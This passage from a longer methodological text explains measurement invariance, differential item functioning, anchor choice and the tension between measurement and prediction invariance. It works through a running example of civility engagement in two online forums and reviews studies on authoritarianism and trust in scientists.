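Conditioning on exposure can still mislead when a feed is personalized. Suppose that half the members of each forum are enthusiasts who click on 30 percent of the civil posts they see, and the other half click on 10 percent. Eastfield shows everyone the same share of civil posts, so its members click on 20 percent of them overall. Millbrook's algorithm uses past clicks to show enthusiasts more civil posts. Out of every 100 posts, an enthusiast sees 50 civil ones and any other member sees 10. Together, two such members click on 15 + 1 = 16 of the 60 civil posts they see, or 27 percent. Millbrook's members therefore seem to like civil posts more than Eastfield's do.

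The analyst can correct this by weighting each displayed post by one divided by the probability that the member would see it. In Millbrook, a civil post counts 2 times if an enthusiast saw it (1/0.5) and 10 times if someone else did (1/0.1):

weighted click rate = (15 × 2 + 1 × 10) / (50 × 2 + 10 × 10) = 40 / 200 = 20%

To use this method, the analyst needs the probabilities from the platform, which has to record them when it builds each feed. The analyst can estimate them later, but the estimates will be wrong if the algorithm used information the analyst doesn't have. Small probabilities also make the results noisy. If the algorithm showed civil posts to uninterested members only 1 percent of the time, each of those posts would count 100 times, and a few accidental clicks could change the result. If it never showed those members civil posts, the analyst could not use weighting to learn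 how they would have responded.

Randomized exposure avoids most of these problems. Each forum could reserve a small share of its feed for posts chosen at random, as Twitter once did with some notifications. The analyst would then know each post's probability of being shown, because the forum would have set it. Ideally, both forums would draw on the same pool of posts and display them in the same format and positions.

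The experiment needs a manageable amount of data. If each forum randomly shows 5,000 civil posts and 5,000 others, and members click at the rates above, the standard error of the difference between the two forums' civility weights is about 0.08, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.3. A forum with 400 members who each view 100 posts a day could collect this data in 25 days by choosing one in every hundred posts at random. However, the platform has to agree to the experiment, and members have to put up with some posts they would rather not see.

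A shared pool works better for tone than for local relevance, since a post about Eastfield's school closure isn't local in Millbrook. Randomization also doesn't remove the effects of each forum's history. Millbrook's members are used to seeing few civil posts, so they might open more civil posts because they are novel, or fewer because they have stopped looking for them. The same random posts could then produce different weights in two groups that care equally about civility.

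## How is comparability between groups tested?

Even when both forums show members the same random posts, a reply or a share may take more concern for civility in one forum than in the other. Psychologists look for this problem in questionnaires by testing for measurement invariance. A response x is invariant if

P(x | construct, group) = P(x | construct)

The left side is the probability of a response among members of one group who have a given level of the construct. If the equation holds and two members care equally about civility, knowing which forum each belongs to doesn't help predict whether they will like a civil post. The forums' average responses can still differ, but only because their members differ in how much they care about civility.

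Nobody can observe the construct, so analysts can't check the equation directly. Instead, they usually collect several indicators and test whether these relate to one another in the same way in both groups.

### Four levels of invariance

Suppose the analyst records how much more often each member likes civil posts than rude ones, out of those they saw, and does the same for shares and replies. These are three indicators of concern for civility. The standard model for each one is

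x = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose level of the construct is zero. The loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the score. Because the construct has no natural unit, analysts usually give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group.

Researchers then test four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

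| Level | What must be equal | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect the construct | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Variance of the errors | The spread of the raw scores as well |

Configural invariance would fail if Millbrook's members shared civil posts mainly to mock them, because their sharing wouldn't reflect concern for civility. Metric invariance would fail if each additional unit of concern raised the sharing score by 0.7 in Eastfield but only 0.35 in Millbrook, perhaps because Millbrook's app hides the share button in a menu. Strict invariance would fail if likes were more erratic in one forum than in the other.

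Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) explain in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance is enough to compare both the estimated construct and the raw averages when indicators can take any value. Scalar invariance isn't enough for many behavioral traces, which record only whether someone did something.

### A difference that comes from replies alone

Suppose the members of both forums care equally about civility on average, and each indicator has a loading of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1. But Eastfield's app offers a one-tap "Thanks!" reply under civil posts, which adds 0.3 to every member's reply score regardless of how much that member cares about civility.

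| | Eastfield | Millbrook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average concern for civility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average of the three indicators | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 members in each forum, the difference of 0.1 in the last row has a standard error of about 0.04, so the analyst would find the difference statistically significant. The analyst would then divide it by the loading of 0.7 and conclude that Eastfield's members care 0.14 standard deviations more about civility.

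The analyst can catch the mistake by fitting a series of models, each adding the constraints of the next level, and comparing them with the same likelihood-ratio statistic as in Swait and Louviere's test for scale. If the added constraints are true and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the net number of constraints added.

At the metric step, the statistic should be small because the loadings are equal. Under the scalar model, any difference between the forums' averages must come from a difference in concern for civility. Since the three indicators have equal loadings, the predicted difference must be the same for all three. The best-fitting prediction is 0.1 for each, but the actual differences are 0, 0 and 0.3. The statistic is about 58, far above 5.99, which it would exceed by chance only 5 percent of the time. (This threshold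 is for two added constraints, because the step equates three intercepts but lets the forums' average concern differ.) Replies are the indicator to examine, because their difference is 0.2 above the prediction, while the other two are 0.1 below it.

Model fit can't be used to test configural invariance with only three indicators. The model has three loadings and three error variances to match the indicators' three variances and three correlations, so it can fit almost any data perfectly. Adding a fourth indicator, such as reading time, would make the fit testable.

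On large platforms, the likelihood-ratio test can also detect differences too small to matter. With 100,000 members in each forum, a shift of only 0.03 in replies would also give a statistic of about 58, although it would change the average of the three indicators by just 0.01. Many researchers therefore look at how much a measure of fit gets worse. One such measure is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which the indicators are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score. At the scalar step, it falls by about 0.04 in the original example and by less than 0.001 in the example with 100,000 members.

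A common rule is to reject invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, use that limit for the scalar and strict steps and a looser one of 0.02 for the metric step. They also limit the changes in two measures of misfit, RMSEA and SRMR, to 0.03 at the metric step and 0.015 at the later steps. These cutoffs are conventions for judging how well a model fits, and they don't measure how far off a comparison of averages is.

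### Why one weight per group can't be tested

The analyst's original comparison had a single civility weight for each forum, 0.7 and 0.4. In the terms of the factor model,

weight = intercept + loading × average concern for civility

Even if the loading is 1 in both forums, the gap of 0.3 could come entirely from concern for civility, entirely from the intercept, or from any mixture of the two, and all of these explanations fit perfectly. The analyst could detect the effect of the "Thanks!" button only because likes and shares gave a different result from replies. With a single weight, there is no other indicator to compare. More clicks would make both weights more precise but wouldn't help the analyst choose between the explanations. The weight for local relevance doesn't help either, since it isn't an indicator of concern for civility.

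The analyst could get more indicators by estimating a separate civility score from each kind of behavior, as in the reply example, or by showing members of both forums the same set of civil posts and treating each post like a question on a test. Both methods require data on individual members, because the loadings depend on whether members who score high on one indicator also score high on the others.

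### When the response is yes or no

A member either likes a post or doesn't. The usual model for such responses assumes that each member has an unobserved inclination to like the post and likes it if that inclination exceeds a threshold. The inclination follows the same equation as before, and the thresholds take over the role of the intercepts.

Unequal error variances can create a difference between averages even if everything else is equal. Suppose the two forums have the same average concern for civility, the same loading of 0.6 and the same threshold, and 28 percent of Eastfield's members like a certain post. If the error variance is 2.25 times as large in Millbrook, 33 percent of its members will like the post, because more of them exceed the threshold by chance. The effect reverses for a popular post. If 72 percent of Eastfield's members like it, only 67 percent of Millbrook's will.

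With one post, the analyst can't tell erratic responses from greater concern. Millbrook's figure would also be 33 percent if its errors were the same as Eastfield's and its members cared a quarter of a standard deviation more about civility. Separating weights from the randomness of choices in a logit model is a similar problem.

Tse and colleagues show that using several yes-or-no items doesn't solve the problem if every item's error variance can differ between groups. To compare averages of the construct, the analyst needs strict invariance, or at least a model that correctly holds some error variances equal. With three or more ordered responses, such as star ratings, scalar invariance is enough to compare averages of the construct. Comparing raw averages requires strict invariance for both kinds of item.

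In one set of simulations, two groups had the same average level of the construct, but three of ten items had error variances 2.25 times as large in one group as in the other. A test comparing raw averages should have found a false difference in only 5 percent of datasets, but it found one in up to 18 percent with yes-or-no items and 20 percent with seven response categories. With 2,000 people in each group, the rate could exceed 50 percent. Estimating the construct with a scalar model didn't help with yes-or-no items, where false differences appeared in up to 30 percent of datasets and the estimates were biased even when the items were strictly invariant.

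Researchers often skip the strict test. Tse and colleagues found 31 articles from 2017 and 2018 that tested invariance with this kind of model and ordered responses, and only 42 percent tested strict invariance. Some common estimation methods hold the error variances equal from the start, so an analyst should check whether the software does this before interpreting a scalar result.

### Differential item functioning and the choice of anchors

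Test developers study the same problem one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if people with the same level of the construct answer it differently depending on their group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods for finding it. They distinguish it from "impact", a real difference between groups in the construct, which also makes their answers differ. They add that a question with differential functioning isn't necessarily unfair, but that someone should look at why it works differently.

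The older methods match people on their total scores. If members of both forums see the same five civil posts, the analyst can take those who clicked on the same number of the first four and compare how often members of each forum clicked on the fifth. A difference suggests that the fifth post works differently in the two forums. But if the first four posts also favor one forum, the analyst has matched people who aren't comparable.

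Newer methods estimate the construct and the item properties together. They need anchors, items the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups, to put the groups on a common scale. Wallin and Huang give a numerical example with five items, which could be the five posts. The table shows, for each post, how much higher the log odds of a click are in Millbrook than in Eastfield among members who care equally about civility.

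| | If posts 1 to 3 are the anchors | If post 5 is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Post 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Post 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Post 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Post 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Millbrook's average concern minus Eastfield's | 0 | 0.8 |

Both columns predict the same clicks. In the left column, members of both forums care equally about civility, and two posts get extra clicks in Millbrook, perhaps because people there know who wrote them. In the right column, Millbrook's members care much more about civility, but four of the posts appeal to them less than expected. The analyst has to use something other than the clicks to choose between these accounts.

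Analysts who don't know which items are sound can, for example, start with a provisional set of anchors, remove the items that seem to work differently between groups, and repeat until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable set may still contain bad anchors, because each round of results depends on the set from the round before.

Another option is to assume that most items work the same way in both groups. In the example, choosing the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences sets the median difference to zero, which recovers the left column. But if post 3 had also favored Millbrook by 0.6, the median would have been 0.6, and the analyst would have credited Millbrook's members with concern for civility that they don't have.

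Partial invariance keeps the equality constraints on the items that seem sound and drops them for the rest. In the reply example, the analyst would let the reply intercept differ and correctly estimate no difference in concern. An analyst who instead kept the reply intercept equal and let the intercepts for likes and shares differ would conclude that Eastfield's members care 0.43 standard deviations more. That model would fit just as well, although it lets two intercepts differ instead of one. Knowing about the "Thanks!" button is the analyst's best reason to reject it.

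Alignment is a method for comparing many groups, where exact equality is rarely realistic. It starts from the configural model, in which each group has its own loadings and intercepts. Software then searches for the group averages and spreads that leave the simplest pattern of item differences across groups. No item has to be exactly equal in every group, but the result depends on how simplicity is defined.

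None of these methods can detect a shift that affects every item equally. Suppose Millbrook's headline-only display hides the tone of posts and lowers the log odds of a click on every civil post by 0.4. All five posts would pass the test, and the analyst would report that Millbrook's members care less about civility. Wallin and Huang list widespread differential functioning in one direction as an open problem for methods without known anchors. This problem is likely on a platform because a change to an app tends to affect every post at once. The forums could avoid it by using the same display during the test.

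A failed test also doesn't mean a comparison of averages is badly wrong. If Eastfield's app raised replies by 0.3 and lowered shares by 0.3, the two effects would cancel in the average of the indicators. Small effects in the same direction can add up instead. Wallin and Huang therefore recommend reporting the size of the differences and how much the conclusion changes under other plausible anchors.

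### Authoritarianism among Black and White Americans

Black Americans score higher than White Americans on a common survey measure of authoritarianism, but express more egalitarian views on policy. The measure asks people which of two qualities matters more in a child, using pairs such as independence and respect for elders, or self-reliance and obedience. It doesn't mention politics. Someone might choose respect for elders because of a family norm about age, or obedience because they think it keeps a child safe in a hostile environment.

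Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, tested whether an authoritarianism measure was comparable between Black and White respondents in four US surveys from 2008 and 2016. Requiring equal loadings across the two groups didn't significantly worsen the model's fit in any survey, but requiring equal thresholds did in all four. In most of the surveys, Black respondents gave the "authoritarian" answer at a lower estimated level of authoritarianism than White respondents did, so raw scores would exaggerate the gap between the groups. When Zheng adjusted for this, the gap shrank but remained, except in one of the 2008 surveys, which didn't follow the pattern.

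This is good evidence that the raw gap isn't a clean comparison. The evidence for the remaining gap is weaker, mostly because of the anchors. Zheng chose four anchor items for each survey from other topics, such as optimism or enjoyment of complex thinking, reasoning that they have little to do with authoritarianism. But an item can only help locate a group on the authoritarianism scale if it reflects authoritarianism. If an item's loading is close to zero, raising a group's estimated authoritarianism hardly changes the predicted answers to that item, so holding the item equal across groups hardly limits the estimate.

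The anchors also failed their own test for equal thresholds in three of the four surveys. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings. But in Wallin and Huang's model, if only the loadings are equal, an analyst could raise a group's average and adjust the thresholds to compensate without changing any prediction. Finally, the child-rearing questions have only two possible answers, and Tse and colleagues showed that comparing averages on such questions also requires assumptions about the error variances.

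### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

Yang and Ma reanalyzed a 2025 study by Cologna and colleagues that ranked 68 countries and regions by how much people trust scientists. The 69,534 respondents answered 12 questions, three each about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness.

The loadings passed the test but the intercepts failed. In the main analysis, the CFI fell from 0.956 to 0.950 at the metric step and then to 0.921 at the scalar step, and the second drop was nearly three times the limit. RMSEA and SRMR stayed within their limits at the scalar step, so the intercepts failed only on the CFI.

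A partial invariance model failed to reach a solution, so Yang and Ma tried alignment. In the main analysis, alignment gave acceptable results only for benevolence and openness, and they dropped competence and integrity from the aligned score. They used a version that minimizes squared differences. With two groups and equal loadings, that rule sets the average difference to zero instead of the median difference. In the five-post example, it would wrongly attribute 0.28 to Millbrook's concern for civility.

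With the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, but most of the change came from dropping half of the questions. Yang and Ma also ranked the countries by the raw scores for benevolence and openness, without alignment.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 questions, and six questions without alignment | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
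| All 12 questions, and six questions with alignment | 0.971 | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Six questions, without and with alignment | 0.995 | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |

The last row shows the effect of alignment alone, which typically moved a country by one place or not at all. Yang and Ma found something similar when they looked at who trusts scientists. In the original study, people with more populist attitudes toward science trusted scientists less. The aligned scores didn't show this association, but the coefficient for the 12-question score differed significantly from those for both six-question scores, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

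The failure of scalar invariance made little difference to the overall order of countries on the questions about benevolence and openness. A reader could still trust a comparison between a country near the top and one near the bottom, but not a difference of a few places. The study can't show whether the same holds for competence and integrity, because alignment didn't produce acceptable scores for them in the main analysis.

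### Using activity logs to explain a difference

Behavioral traces can also help researchers find out why a test question works differently in two groups. In *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025) used logs from an international test in which adults solved everyday problems on a computer. They analyzed 13 tasks completed by 8,398 people in 17 countries, and compared groups by age, income and gender. When people older and younger than about 47 had the same estimated skill, 12 of the tasks still worked differently for the two groups.

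The method treats the difference as the result of a second trait that the task wasn't meant to measure, such as familiarity with a mouse:

1. The researchers estimate each person's skill from their answers, ideally using only tasks that work the same way in all groups.
2. Software turns each person's sequence of clicks, drags and keystrokes into 100 numbers.
3. For each task that works differently, the researchers combine these numbers into one score. They choose the combination that leaves a person's group with as little power as possible to predict the answer, once the model includes skill and the new score.
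4. They estimate skill again, allowing for the new scores.

One task asked people to sort replies to a party invitation into two email folders. The new score for this task correlated 0.61 with whether a person had dragged and dropped the emails. People who dragged them got the task right 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the rest. The researchers suggest that older people may be less used to dragging or make more mistakes with small type and closely spaced folders. If so, the task partly measured how well people handle a particular interface.

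The correction can make a task less informative about skill. The logs could predict perfectly whether someone had solved a task, so a score built from them can capture skill as well as the nuisance. In the nonlinear version of the model, correcting for age cut the information that the party task gave about skill from 0.83 to 0.20. For a task about buying a book online, information fell from 0.51 to 0.01, which made the task almost useless. In the linear version, information increased.

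Chen and colleagues also lacked anchors, or tasks they knew to be sound, so they first estimated skill from all 13 tasks. Older people did much worse on the party task than younger people with the same estimated skill, but better on seven other tasks. Some of those seven differences could be artifacts, because if the party task made older people's skill look too low, they would seem to do better than expected on the other tasks.

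Wallin and Huang caution that a recorded behavior may not have caused a group difference, even if the difference shrinks when researchers adjust for that behavior. A quick response, for example, could mean fluency, guessing or boredom. A smaller difference is even weaker evidence about causes in Chen and colleagues' method, because they chose the new scores to make the difference smaller.

### Applying the tests to engagement

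Zheng and Yang and Ma tested answers to survey questions, and Chen and colleagues tested tasks with right and wrong answers. None of them tested whether likes, shares or clicks measure a value the same way in two groups, so an analyst can't use their results to estimate how often engagement data would pass such a test.

To run such a test, Eastfield and Millbrook could show random samples of their members the same civil and rude posts, in the same format, and record at least four kinds of response. The analyst should choose the anchors before seeing the results, based on what is known about the two apps. Reading time might be a reasonable anchor if both apps display posts in full, but replies would be a poor one if only Eastfield has a "Thanks!" button. A few survey questions about civility would add indicators that don't depend on either app, though the analyst would have to test those for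 invariance too.

Researchers also need to check that the groups' logs are comparable. Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* that different systems may record similar actions under different names or in different amounts of detail, and that researchers have no standard procedure for cleaning the records. If Eastfield's software logged an edited reply as two replies and Millbrook's logged it as one, Eastfield's reply scores could be higher for that reason alone.

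Comparability is also harder to test when responses are rare. If members reply to one post in a hundred, someone who sees 100 posts will leave about one reply, which is almost no evidence of how they respond to civil posts in particular. The analyst would need data over a long period for each member, or a very large number of members, to estimate the loading for replies well enough to compare it between the forums.

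## Must measurement be invariant before groups can be compared?

Comparisons between countries often fail the scalar test, which requires equal loadings and intercepts. Many specialists think researchers should not compare averages when this happens, because that would be like comparing "chopsticks with forks". Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, recounts how critics came to reject this rule. They think it wastes good data, and that passing the test guarantees much less than its defenders claim.

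### When answers run out of room

The best-known dispute concerns emancipative values, roughly a preference for personal freedom and equal opportunities, which international surveys measure with several questions. When an invariance test fails, specialists often conclude that people in different countries understood the questions differently. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that a main cause is the limited range of survey scales. If two countries have very different averages, the answers in one of them may bunch up at one end of the scale.

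Suppose members of both forums rate two civil posts from one to five stars, and their ratings depend only on how much they care about civility.

| Concern for civility | Stars for a popular post | Stars for a less popular post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 (would give 6) | 5 |

Millbrook's members are spread evenly over the levels 0, 1 and 2, so each extra unit of concern adds one star to both posts. Eastfield's members are spread over 1, 2 and 3, where each extra unit still adds one star to the less popular post but, on average, only half a star to the popular one. A standard factor model would produce a different loading for the popular post in Eastfield.

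But two members with the same level of concern give the same ratings whichever forum they belong to, so the ratings are invariant. The test fails only because the model is linear. Welzel and colleagues are therefore right that a failed test doesn't prove that groups understand the items differently.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered answers already exist. Such a model treats five stars as "at least this much", so the lack of a sixth star needn't distort the loadings. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stand by their claim and offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages produce non-invariance on closed scales. They especially criticize the "mainstream version" of the test. The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust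 a linear test when answers are near the end of a scale, but a weaker reason to give up testing.

The same problem affects engagement. A member who already likes nearly every civil post has little room to show more concern by liking.

### Can outside evidence replace the test?

Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance did no harm in practice, because emancipative values still had the expected relations with other variables. Welzel made a similar argument earlier in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), objecting that scholars often reject a measure because its items lack "internal coherence", even when it has strong links to the things it should predict. This is close to Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network of expected relations, with more weight on those relations than on agreement among the items.

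Meuleman and colleagues object that comparing these relations across countries already assumes the measure is comparable. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that bias can also produce the relations a theory predicts. Their evidence includes earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and an index of attitudes to personal choice from the World Values Survey.

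Imagine 20 forums whose members all care equally about civility. Ten use an app with a "Thanks!" button like Eastfield's, which raises each forum's average civility score from 0 to 0.1. The same app has a good spam and abuse filter, so these forums have two abusive posts per thousand while the others have four. Across the 20 forums, civility scores and abuse rates have a correlation of −1. The app caused both differences, but an analyst would probably take the correlation as excellent evidence that the scores measure concern for civility.

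The rejoinder emphasizes that emancipative values explain and predict other variables well. Such predictive power is enough to forecast which forums will have less abuse, but it doesn't establish that their members care more about civility, since a biased score can also predict abuse very well.

### Constructs that cause their indicators, and indexes made of them

Meuleman and colleagues' other objection concerns whether a value causes its indicators, as in a reflective model, or is made up of them, as in a formative model. If concern for civility makes people like, share and reply to civil posts, a member with more of it should tend to do more of all three. Bratt's example of a formative construct is alcohol consumption, the total of what someone drinks. A person who switches from wine to beer may drink as much as before, and beer and wine needn't be correlated for the total to be meaningful.

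Invariance tests rely on correlations among indicators, so they suit reflective constructs. In *Comparability of Formative Measures*, Sokolov (2021) points out that the usual factor models can't test a formative measure, because its components don't have to correlate strongly. Sokolov also finds it somewhat self-contradictory to test formative measures with criteria copied from reflective ones.

Welzel and colleagues treat emancipative values as formative. On this view, two countries can reach the same total with different mixtures of components, an idea that Welzel and Ronald Inglehart called compositional substitutability. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical justification for this and doesn't discuss how much harder it makes validation.

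An engagement score is formative, meaning that a platform calculates it by adding up behaviors. The result depends on the weights the designers choose. Suppose Eastfield's members average 10 likes and 2 replies a week, while Millbrook's average 20 likes and 1 reply. If a like counts as one point, Eastfield scores higher only if a reply counts as more than 10.

| Points for a reply | Eastfield's score | Millbrook's score |
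|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 27 | 64 | 47 |

Either forum can score higher depending on the weights, and no factor model can determine which weights are right. The designers have to decide how much a reply matters for their purpose and make sure that the components are comparable. A total of drinks is misleading if a "glass of wine" is twice as large in one country as in another, and a total of replies is misleading if one app counts an edited reply twice.

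The claim that Eastfield's members *value* civility more is reflective, because it explains their behavior by a value that guides it. Milli, Belli and Hardt's model of Twitter is also reflective, since it assumes that valuing a tweet affects how likely someone is to reply or retweet. An analyst who interprets a score as a cause of clicks can't avoid the invariance question by calling the score an index. A formative index that counts things like insults, apologies and thanks would suit a different claim, that Eastfield's members *behave* more civilly. People can behave civilly for reasons other than valuing civility, such as strict moderators.

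### Is invariance necessary?

Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose criticism Bratt discusses, argue that a comparison can be valid without invariance. An average can be meaningful even when its parts differ, just as a drug can have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. In the earlier "Thanks!" example, the average difference of 0.1 correctly describes the forums' likes, shares and replies, even though the whole difference comes from replies.

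The difference in replies may also be part of what the analyst wants to measure. Suppose Eastfield has no "Thanks!" button, but its members have a custom of thanking anyone who corrects them. Removing replies from the comparison would now remove a real difference in how people express civility. In the first case, keeping them would count a design feature as a value. The data could look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know about the forums to choose between these interpretations.

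Statistical corrections still require this choice. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also make a single ranking depend on different items for different pairs. For example, the comparison of Eastfield and Millbrook might depend mostly on likes and shares, while the comparison of Eastfield and a third forum depends mostly on shares and replies.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke still consider invariance tests useful for understanding the quality of the data. They are right that invariance isn't strictly necessary, but an analyst who compares averages without it needs another reason to think that 0.1 reflects concern for civility.

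Bratt tested how much the correction matters, using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. The European Social Survey collected the answers in 11 rounds between 2002 and 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions. For each round, Bratt compared countries' simple averages with scores from alignment, a method that adjusts for differences between countries in how the questions work.

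The two methods gave nearly the same results across countries, with correlations of 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. They agreed less on how political trust had changed within some countries, with correlations over time of 0.904 for the United Kingdom and 0.786 for Belgium. This is probably because countries differ a lot from each other, so a small bias rarely changes their order, but the same bias can distort a small change within one country.

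Simple averages also had narrower confidence intervals than the aligned scores. Bratt therefore recommends simple averages for describing groups, but not for more advanced analyses, and still considers invariance testing crucial to cross-cultural research. Funder and Gardiner (2024), whom Bratt cites, object to using factor scores as the benchmark because this assumes, without showing, that factor scores are better. Close agreement could also mean that both methods share the same error.

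### Is invariance enough?

Raykov argues that invariance isn't sufficient either, because identical factor models don't guarantee that the factors are the same thing. Likes, shares and replies might all depend on concern for civility in Eastfield and on a wish to please the moderators in Millbrook. If the loadings, intercepts and error variances happened to match, the forums would pass every invariance test, but the analyst would be comparing two different motives.

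Bratt found a real case in which the test missed a known problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People may express more trust to make a better impression when an interviewer is present. Reported trust fell in the countries that switched and rose again in the next round, when interviewers returned. Countries that kept their interviewers showed no such drop.

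Bratt then ran alignment on 23 countries that took part in rounds 9, 10 and 11. The table shows the share of loadings and intercepts that the method flagged as different.

| | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The round with the known problem looked *more* comparable than the rounds before and after it, probably because removing the interviewer lowered the answers to all the questions by similar amounts. In a factor model, such a uniform drop looks like a real fall in trust. The pandemic could have reduced trust in some countries, but to explain the drop, it would have to have done so mainly in those that changed their method. The effect of Millbrook's headline-only display could go undetected in the same way.

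The tests can still detect some differences in meaning. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* describes five experiments on whether they do. In the first, participants answered questions about belief in free will and about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense concept. This is a good design because the researchers know in advance that two groups are answering about different things, but it can't establish that the tests will detect every such difference. Bratt's case shows that passing a test doesn't guarantee comparability.

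Funder and Gardiner also call the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging", and fear that it penalizes researchers who collect data in several countries compared with those who study only students on their own campus. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology, because the standard arose from concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals.

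*Don't let MI be misunderstood* presents invariance as a claim about causes as well as a statistical requirement. In the forum example, group membership affects replies through the "Thanks!" button, a path that bypasses concern for civility. Finding such a path is useful even if it prevents a comparison, because the analyst learns something about how the forum works.

### Equal measurement and unequal prediction

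Even a perfectly invariant measure can mislead someone who uses it to predict. Roger Millsap proved in 1995 that measurement invariance generally conflicts with equal prediction, which means that people with the same score have the same expected outcome in both groups. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, describes this as a duality in which either property can hold, but both hold together only under restrictive conditions.

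Suppose each member has a civility score equal to their true concern plus random error. True concern averages 0 in Millbrook and 1 in Eastfield. Within each forum, true concern and error both have a variance of 1, so the score has a reliability of 0.5. The measurement is invariant because the same true concern produces the same distribution of scores in either forum.

Now take one member from each forum with a score of 1. Kelley's formula, a standard result in test theory, gives their expected true concern:

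expected concern = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × score

Millbrook: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Eastfield: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0

In Millbrook, a score of 1 is above average, and people with above-average scores have usually had some luck. With a reliability of 0.5, half of a score's distance from the average is probably error. In Eastfield, a score of 1 is average, so we have no reason to expect that luck raised it. For any given score, the expected true score is 0.5 higher in Eastfield than in Millbrook.

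Suppose the platform wants to predict how strongly members will object to insults next month, and that this depends only on their true concern, in the same way in both forums. On a suitable scale, the expected objection equals the expected concern. A single straight line fitted to equal numbers of members from each forum would predict about 0.78 for everyone with a score of 1, which is too high for Millbrook and too low for Eastfield. An auditor might attribute these errors to the score, even though it relates to concern in the same way in both forums.

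Conversely, biased measurement can make predictions equal across groups. Suppose that a feature of Eastfield's app adds 1 to every member's score without changing anyone's concern, so Eastfield's average score is now 2. A member with a score of 2 now has an expected concern of 1.0 in Eastfield, the same as in Millbrook (0.5 × 2). The rule "half the score" predicts correctly in both forums at every score, but the average scores differ by 2 while the members' average concern differs by only 1.

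The conflict also affects decisions that use a cutoff. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that an invariant test generally has different error rates in groups with different averages. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and generalized these results. For example, both forums might award a "civil member" badge for scores above 1, which a member deserves if their true concern is above 1. If true concern and error follow bell curves, the original invariant score then gives the following figures.

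| | Eastfield | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving members who get the badge | 75% | 68% |
| Undeserving members who don't get it | 75% | 84% |
| Badge holders who deserve it | 75% | 45% |

More than half of Millbrook's badges go to members who don't deserve them, because few members there have a true concern above 1 and many who fall just short score above the cutoff by chance. Using a different cutoff in each forum could equalize one of these rates, but then members with the same score would get different treatment.

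### Comparing two people from different groups

Sočan examines when two people with the same total score can be expected to have the same level of the construct. Scalar invariance isn't enough. The groups must also have the same average level of the construct and the same reliability, which Sočan measures with a coefficient called omega. If only the averages differ, the expected difference between two people with the same score is

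difference = difference between group averages × (1 − omega)

In the example, this is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With an omega of 0.9, it would be 0.1. Individual weights estimated from clicks could be much less reliable. If their reliability were 0.045, as in the earlier calculation based on PRISM's weights for length, two members with the same estimate would differ by 95.5 percent of the difference between their groups. Almost everything the analyst could infer about their values would come from their group membership.

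Unequal reliability matters even when the groups have the same average. Suppose Eastfield's members click much more often, so their scores have a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.4 in Millbrook. A score 1 unit above the shared average then implies an expected concern 0.8 units above average in Eastfield but only 0.4 in Millbrook. For the same score below the average, expected concern is lower in Eastfield than in Millbrook.

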